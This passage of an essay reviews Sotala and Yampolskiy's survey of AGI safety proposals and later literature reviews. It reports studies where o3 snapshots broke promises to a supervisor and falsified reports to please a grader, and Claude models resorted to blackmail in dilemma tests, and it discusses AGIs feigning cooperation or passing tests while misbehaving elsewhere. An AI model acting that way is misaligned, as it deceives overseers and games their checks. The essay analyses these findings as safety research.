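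The caution depends on the numbers, though. Somebody has to decide that losing the wood is five times as bad as gaining the houses is good, and a list of people's choices may not settle that. The right answer must also be among the hypotheses. If people cared mostly about the drinking water under the wood, a machine with only these two hypotheses could grow more and more confident in a wrong one.

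Sotala and Yampolskiy's deeper objection is that people may not have utility functions to discover. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has preferences that no set of scores can match. Human decisions seem to come from several competing systems, only some of which work like utility functions, so a learner may be wrong to treat such circular choices as random errors around a "true" function. Preferences also change over time, and people have preferences about their preferences, as when an addict wants a drug but wishes they didn't.

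Such cases suggest that an AGI should follow what people would want after reflection. Yudkowsky calls his version *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) and defines it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. The AGI would act where people's improved wishes agree. Nick Tarleton, who finds the idea promising, lists among its desirable features that only one superintelligent AGI exists and that it takes control of the world. Accepting this would require a great deal of trust in a definition that Sotala and Yampolskiy call vague.

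Computing CEV might mean modelling everyone on Earth as they grew wiser and influenced one another. The AGI would have to behave safely while it worked out what people wanted, or it could do vast damage. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate values, with no objective reason to choose one. Goertzel and Joel Pitt propose that people and AGIs explore future scenarios together, as in a method used to help end apartheid in South Africa. This needs less computing, but it would fail if AGIs took control before they had learned the right values, and anyone who stood to lose could block a consensus.

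Sotala and Yampolskiy still rank value learning among the most important approaches to work on, because it is the only top-down approach that properly accounts for the complexity of value. That is a good reason to study it, but it isn't evidence that value learning can work. A result from present systems gives a small reason for caution. Developers train *preference models* to predict which answers people will like. When Kutasov and colleagues used one to pick out good examples of behaviour in ethical dilemmas, it did worse than simply checking whether the AI had resisted temptation. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper behaviour in that setting.

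### Rewarding good behaviour

*Bottom-up* approaches are meant to produce good behaviour without a moral theory. Hall hoped that competition among AGIs would favour traits such as honesty and long-term planning. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI would do even better by seeming cooperative and cheating when nobody can punish it, and that an AGI far more powerful than people would have little need for their cooperation.

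*Reinforcement learning* trains a system to take the actions that earn it the most reward. To make an AGI safe, designers would reward ethical choices and let the AGI work out the rules. Hibbard proposed teaching AGIs to value human happiness this way. He later withdrew the idea because an AGI could earn its reward by altering people to be maximally happy, even against their will.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that the reward-based approach isn't "workable". They argue that the learner's goal is the reward itself, so the learner stays safe only while people can keep it from getting the reward in other ways. They also warn that an AGI might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, because the processes behind its good behaviour may differ from a person's.

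Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, both to make models more capable and to make them less harmful. Sotala and Yampolskiy were judging whether the method was "workable" for making AGI safe, not predicting whether it would be used, so its success at producing capable systems doesn't contradict their verdict. But the verdict has aged badly in practice, because by dismissing the approach they left little advice for people who now have to make systems trained by reinforcement learning safer.

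Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning about tests and their assumption that the learner's goal is reward each need separate treatment. A model can learn actions that earn reward without representing the reward, so experiments are needed to find out whether it comes to pursue reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test to distinguish a model that wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, from a model that wants what its developers want. The two behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right things. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped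 the two preferences. None of the documents showed how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on early and late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of swapping the grader's preferences therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, which gave the models an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

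The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. So a reward-seeking model can behave very well under good supervision, which fits the survey's claim that such a system is safe only while people control the reward. It would also pass an honesty test whenever it inferred that the test rewarded honesty, so passing would reveal little about how it behaves unsupervised. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the result.

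Kutasov and colleagues found more hopeful evidence when they tried to stop the blackmail. They first trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples, very similar to the test, in which an AI resisted temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. They then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This reduced misconduct to about 1% with 3 million tokens (word fragments) of text, whereas the near copies of the test had needed 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit.

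That result counts against any claim that good behaviour can't carry over to new situations. The near copies, however, support the survey's warning, because training on them improved the test score without improving results in separate audits. Most of these experiments trained models to imitate written examples and didn't use rewards, though in a further experiment the benefits of similar training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns reward.

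Good behaviour in training can also be consistent with different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are more favorable to *human-like AGI*, which would learn values by having a mind similar to ours. Some of the proposals they review would use artificial neural networks to learn moral principles too complex to write down. They think this might work if values are not too fragile, but a small departure from the human pattern could produce values that most people would hate. Humans also abuse power, so even an accurate copy of a human mind might be unsafe. Today's language models, which are neural networks trained on human writing, have a related problem. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude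 relied on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave, and they reduced the blackmail partly by adding stories about admirable AIs to its training.

### Weaker motives and a temporary guardian

*Motivational weaknesses* make an AGI easier to control without making its values safer. One is a high discount rate, which makes the AGI care little about the future. If a reward lost half its value with each day of delay, a million points due in 20 days would be worth less than one point now, so the AGI would have little reason to carry out a long plot. But it might still reach distant goals through a series of short-term ones.

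Shulman suggests giving an AGI goals that are easy to satisfy. If it got 99 points for cooperating, 100 for seizing power and none for trying and failing, it would gain from rebelling only when its chance of success was above 99%. However, an AGI whose reward depends on looking well behaved has a reason to hide misbehaviour. Other proposals would make an AGI indifferent to the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, or limit how fast it improves itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider such built-in constraints worth studying but expect competition to tempt owners to remove them.

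Goertzel's more ambitious "AGI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than humans and control surveillance systems and a huge force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, including more advanced AGIs, and hand over power after a fixed time. Sotala and Yampolskiy see promise in the idea but doubt that its goals would be any easier to specify than those of a freer AGI. That doubt seems to outweigh the promise, because an AGI with that much power and slightly wrong goals would itself be a catastrophe.

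### What a proof can guarantee

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. If small errors in an AGI's values could be disastrous, its goals must not drift when it rewrites itself. Designers could therefore require it to prove, before each change, that the change would preserve its goals. The *Gödel machine*, a related theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will further its goals.

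A proof shows that a conclusion follows from assumptions, but those assumptions may not fit the real machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of cryptographic protocols that attackers broke after researchers had proved them secure. The proofs were correct, but they didn't accurately describe how the protocols worked in practice.

Engineers try to prove much easier things about ordinary software. For example, they might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

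A proof that a program has no memory errors relies on an exact definition of a memory error, and it covers one specified program and a limited range of inputs. Nobody has a comparable definition of "still respects human values", and in a neural network no line of code contains the goal. Writing proofs faster wouldn't solve either problem. Even a perfect proof that an AGI will keep its goals wouldn't make it safe if the goals were wrong, because verification guards against technical failure but not philosophical failure.

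The safety theorem for the Scientist AI illustrates how much can rest on assumptions. Bengio and colleagues prove, under a condition on training, that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective equally well. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem doesn't supply real values, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small. They also state that the result doesn't cover misuse, the safety of agents built on the predictor, or whether the predictor's data are good enough for it to recognise the relevant dangers.

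Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that proving an AGI keeps its values may be impossible, but still want people to try.

### The shortlists

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy single out regulation, merging with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. The last three could help a careful team build an AGI, but they wouldn't stop a careless team elsewhere or contain a sufficiently intelligent system.

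Sotala and Yampolskiy's list of promising long-term approaches has only value learning and human-like architectures. They expect value learning to be more reliable if it can be made to work, and human-like designs to be easier to build. They describe formal verification as an important tool for either. The AGI Nanny is on neither this list nor their short-term one. Their main recommendation is to fund more research on safe AGI.

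Sotala and Yampolskiy also require less of an AGI than the discussion of CEV suggests. By "human values" they mean at least some very basic ones: avoiding unnecessary suffering, preserving humanity and forbidding forced changes to people's brains. Most people could agree on those long before anyone worked out what humanity would want on reflection, although a machine would still need to understand what counts as "unnecessary" or "forced".

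## What influence has it had, and what does it show about literature reviews?

Later reviewers of AGI safety cite the survey, mostly as background. At least two works built on its categories. There is much less evidence that it changed anyone's research.

### Who used it, and for what

Häggström gave the survey its warmest early review in a July 2013 blog post, calling it extremely well researched and its evaluations sober. Häggström also ranked preparing for an AI breakthrough among the five or so biggest questions about the future. The most concrete result of early interest in the survey is its journal publication, which followed from Häggström's Stockholm meeting.

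In late 2019 the publisher's page for the survey listed three recent works that cited it. Yampolskiy wrote one, and James Babcock, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy thank for comments, was the first author of another. Three works are too few to generalise from, but they show how a citation total can mislead, since some of the people citing the survey had helped to make it.

The most informative citation of the survey is in a later review, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. They call the survey extensive but say the field has grown significantly since. They offer their own review as a more up-to-date source of references, but refer readers to the survey for further reading on public policy. They don't discuss the survey's conclusions, even where they might have disagreed. For example, they call reinforcement learning the most promising framework for developing AGI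 and describe ways to manage its dangers, without mentioning that Sotala and Yampolskiy had rejected it as a route to safety.

Two later reviews make even less use of the survey. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) cites it in the introduction for general points, such as the urgent need for ways to control the risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) only lists it among reviews of "emerging or hypothetical issues".

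Other people used the classification. Alexei Turchin, who had commented on the survey, started a map of AGI safety solutions in 2015 to illustrate it, then added his own categories to the original three. The other case is a 2017 paper by Tony Barrett, another commenter, and Seth Baum, a speaker at the Stockholm meeting, which modelled how artificial superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. McLean and colleagues summarise the controls it discusses as review boards, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human capabilities, AI confinement and AI enforcement. The list almost certainly comes from the survey, because all five match its headings in the same order and "enforcement" is an unusual name for having AIs police one another.

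None of this shows that the survey changed what anyone chose to study. A citation proves only that an author knew of the work. Even a close match between the survey and later research can have another explanation. Häggström, who had certainly read the survey, later wrote a chapter called "Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button", which combines two proposals from the survey. But Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had already discussed oracles and resets in a paper that the survey cites, and Häggström could have started from that paper.

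The same problem affects the survey's main recommendation. Research on value learning grew after 2015, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had hoped, but Everitt and colleagues trace much of it to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000 for working out someone's goals from their actions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also covered many of the survey's proposals and reached far more readers. Better evidence of influence would be a researcher who credited the survey with a change of topic, or a project meant to fill a gap it identified.

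### Where the three groups run together

The survey sorts proposals into three groups, according to whether people would act in society, around the AGI, or inside it. But its verdicts mostly depend on whether a proposal gives an AGI safe values or only limits the harm that an AGI with unsafe values can do. Four proposals show this mismatch between the groups and the verdicts.

| Proposal | Group in the survey | What it needs in order to work |
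|---|---|---|
| Integrating AGIs into society | Societal | AGIs with safe values to enforce the rules |
| AGIs policing one another | External constraint | Safe values in most of the AGIs |
| Oracle AI | Internal constraint | Owners who never let it act freely |
| Motivational weaknesses | Internal constraint | People who control the AGI from outside |

Sotala and Yampolskiy noticed most of this themselves. They call mutual policing an "implementation variant" of internal constraints, and they compare Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses to external constraints. Their definition of internal constraints explicitly includes features that only make an AGI easier to control from outside. They list the AGI Nanny twice, once as an internal constraint and once as a form of international mass surveillance.

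The overlap matters to anyone who uses the groups to spread their bets. Imagine a funder who supports integration, mutual policing and value learning, one proposal from each group. To take invented numbers, suppose each has a 30% chance of success. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

But if all three need somebody to work out how to give AGIs safe values, and the chance of that is 30%, then the chance that any of them works is at most 30%, even if the funder supports all three.

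This conclusion depends on Sotala and Yampolskiy's judgement that integration needs AGIs with human values, though. Robin Hanson, who expects shared law to protect human property, would deny that, so on his view the funder has made a separate bet.

Everitt and colleagues avoid some of the trouble by sorting technical work according to the problem it addresses:

- **Value specification:** giving an AGI the right goals.
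- **Reliability:** making sure it keeps them.
- **Corrigibility:** getting it to cooperate when people try to correct it.
- **Security:** protecting it against adversaries.
- **Safe learning:** avoiding fatal mistakes during training.
- **Intelligibility:** making its decisions understandable.

Methods overlap across categories here too. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine act in the same environment while the machine, unsure of its goal, learns it from the person. Everitt and colleagues discuss this method under value specification, and again under corrigibility because a machine that is unsure of its goal can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's terms, the method would be value learning and would also serve as a motivational weakness.

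That kind of overlap matters less, because a method that helps with two problems is more useful. Headings based on problems also show researchers what needs solving, but they leave little room for proposals that aren't about designing an AGI. Everitt and colleagues include a section on public policy, but it mostly covers what governments and organisations were already doing, and they don't assess human enhancement or a ban on AGI as responses. A policymaker who wanted to compare such options would still get more from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey.

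### What comprehensiveness bought, and what it cost

Sotala and Yampolskiy were the first to benefit from their survey, because they had not known all the proposals before they began. If even they didn't know what the field contained, newcomers had little chance of finding out on their own.

The survey also clarified terminology. Some writers used "friendly AI" for any safe AGI, and others only for Yudkowsky's design, in which all other goals follow from benefiting humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy kept "friendly AI" for Yudkowsky's proposal and used "safe AGI" as the general term, so they could discuss his critics without implying that those critics opposed safety. Their category names caught on less well. Everitt and colleagues don't organise their review around external and internal constraints.

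The survey's main benefit was that putting the proposals side by side showed which ones depended on others. Someone who read only about integration, or only about mutual policing, could easily miss that both require a solution to the same unsolved problem.

The report was also long because it was so comprehensive, which delayed its journal publication, and it went out of date quickly. By 2018 Everitt and colleagues could point to research agendas from OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Berkeley, all published since 2016. Several of these had turned broad worries about AGI into concrete problems in machine learning.

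Sotala and Yampolskiy chose what to include by judgement, and this left at least one important gap. The survey's section on value learning covers designs by Tim Freeman, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard, but it doesn't discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a method for learning goals from behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues had already used it in 2007 to teach a computer to fly helicopter acrobatics from a human pilot's example, and the computer flew better than the pilot. The method wouldn't have solved the problem of value learning, since flying a helicopter is much simpler than respecting human values. But Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended value learning, and the method would have given researchers somewhere to start.

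Another worry is that Sotala and Yampolskiy were close to MIRI, whose outlook shaped their comments, as the draft's authors told readers. In the survey's defence, the draft was open to public comment, and the opinions appear in "our view" passages, so readers can use the summaries and ignore the opinions.

The public comment was a safeguard, since those thanked include Hibbard, who had published a critique of Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating human values, and Hanson, who doubted that AGI was a major risk to humanity. Contact with the people whose work it covered also kept the survey accurate. Sotala and Yampolskiy learned from Anthony Berglas himself, not from a paper, that he had changed his mind about restricting hardware.

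The "our view" passages separate opinion from summary less fully than they appear to, because Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue outside them. They answer Francis Heylighen's case against a lone superintelligence in the summary itself, several paragraphs before their verdict. They treat Bill McKibben's examples of countries giving up technologies the same way. Their objections are fair, but a reader who skipped the labelled opinions would still absorb many of their views. The labels also could not correct for their choice of what to include.

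### What a search can show

Häggström called the survey a systematic review of the proposals, using "systematic" in its everyday sense. Some later teams used formal methods. McLean and colleagues followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting how a systematic review found and selected its sources, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published their search terms. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, worked less formally. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), they extracted every measure they could find from a hand-picked set of documents.

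| Review | How the authors chose works | What they included | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Own judgement, with public comment | 314 references | Lasting safety requires AGIs that are safe by design |
| McLean and colleagues | Search of three databases in August 2020, then reference lists | 16 journal articles | Six types of AGI risk, with little research on them in journals |
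| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Search of two databases up to November 2023, plus papers linked to 11 chosen ones | 383 papers out of 2,783 | AI safety research extends far beyond existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | Widely discussed frameworks from 2023–2025 | 831 measures from 13 documents | Measures fall into four categories, with testing and risk management the most common |

A documented search can support claims about how much research exists. McLean and colleagues found 136 records, including duplicates, kept 11 articles, and added five more from reference lists. Half of the 16 were philosophical discussions, and only three described what the AGI would do. This is good evidence that journals had published little detailed work on AGI risk by 2020. Sotala and Yampolskiy could not have supported such a claim, because they did not document what they searched.

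The same rules would have left serious gaps in a review written in 2012. McLean and colleagues excluded books, conference papers, preprints, reviews and anything published informally. None of the eight works by Yudkowsky in the survey's reference list would have qualified, so the review would have missed his original accounts of the fragility of value and coherent extrapolated volition. The rules would also exclude *Superintelligence*, because it is a book, and the survey itself, because it is a review.

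Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested the common idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk by searching for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. Papers on undesirable behaviour, including the few about existential risk, formed the smallest group.

The wording of the search partly explains this. "Robust" is a standard term for methods that cope with noisy data, so a search for it will find many papers about noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did remove papers that gave no clear safety motivation, which reduces the problem. They also acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk at length. Their review therefore shows that a great deal of peer-reviewed safety research concerns ordinary failures, but not how much of the whole field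 does. Readers can still see which choices might have affected the result and run the search again with different words.

Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning was one of the 11 papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh picked by hand as starting points. So even a systematic review may rely on its authors' judgement to make sure it includes an important work.

Saeri and colleagues didn't search systematically either, but they tested their categories more thoroughly than Sotala and Yampolskiy did. They tried several ways of grouping the measures, revised their scheme three times against new documents, and placed 815 of the 831 measures. The other 16 included vague advice such as "avoiding hype". They also tried using language models to extract measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, so people extracted the measures instead.

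Only nine of the 831 measures counted by Saeri and colleagues, about 1%, concern model alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human values and intentions. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered alignment the central problem. The low figure reflects the choice of documents more than the importance of alignment. Two government publications, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the measures, or 45%, and such guidance tends to break procedures into many small steps. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't necessarily indicate importance, and they didn't assess how well any measure works, what it costs or how it interacts with others.

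Their project belongs to a larger effort that others can build on directly. The MIT AI Risk Repository has catalogued more than 1,600 risks by searching the literature and consulting researchers whose work it covers. Its summary of *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the six risk types from McLean and colleagues as one of the repository's source frameworks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses the repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist to see which kinds of risk OpenAI's safety policy prioritizes. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would be hard to use that way because its categories overlap and its entries are arguments rather than items on a list.

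The databases lack those arguments. A database can list "integrate AGIs into society" and "give AGIs safe values" as separate measures and count how many documents recommend each. Someone still has to work out that the first may be useless without the second, through reasoning that a reader can follow and dispute. A narrative review can also include good ideas from blogs, as the survey did.

A review can do both. Sotala and Yampolskiy could have kept their judgements and the blog posts in their survey, and also listed where they had looked and what they had rejected. Readers could then have told whether the survey left out inverse reinforcement learning by oversight or for a reason.
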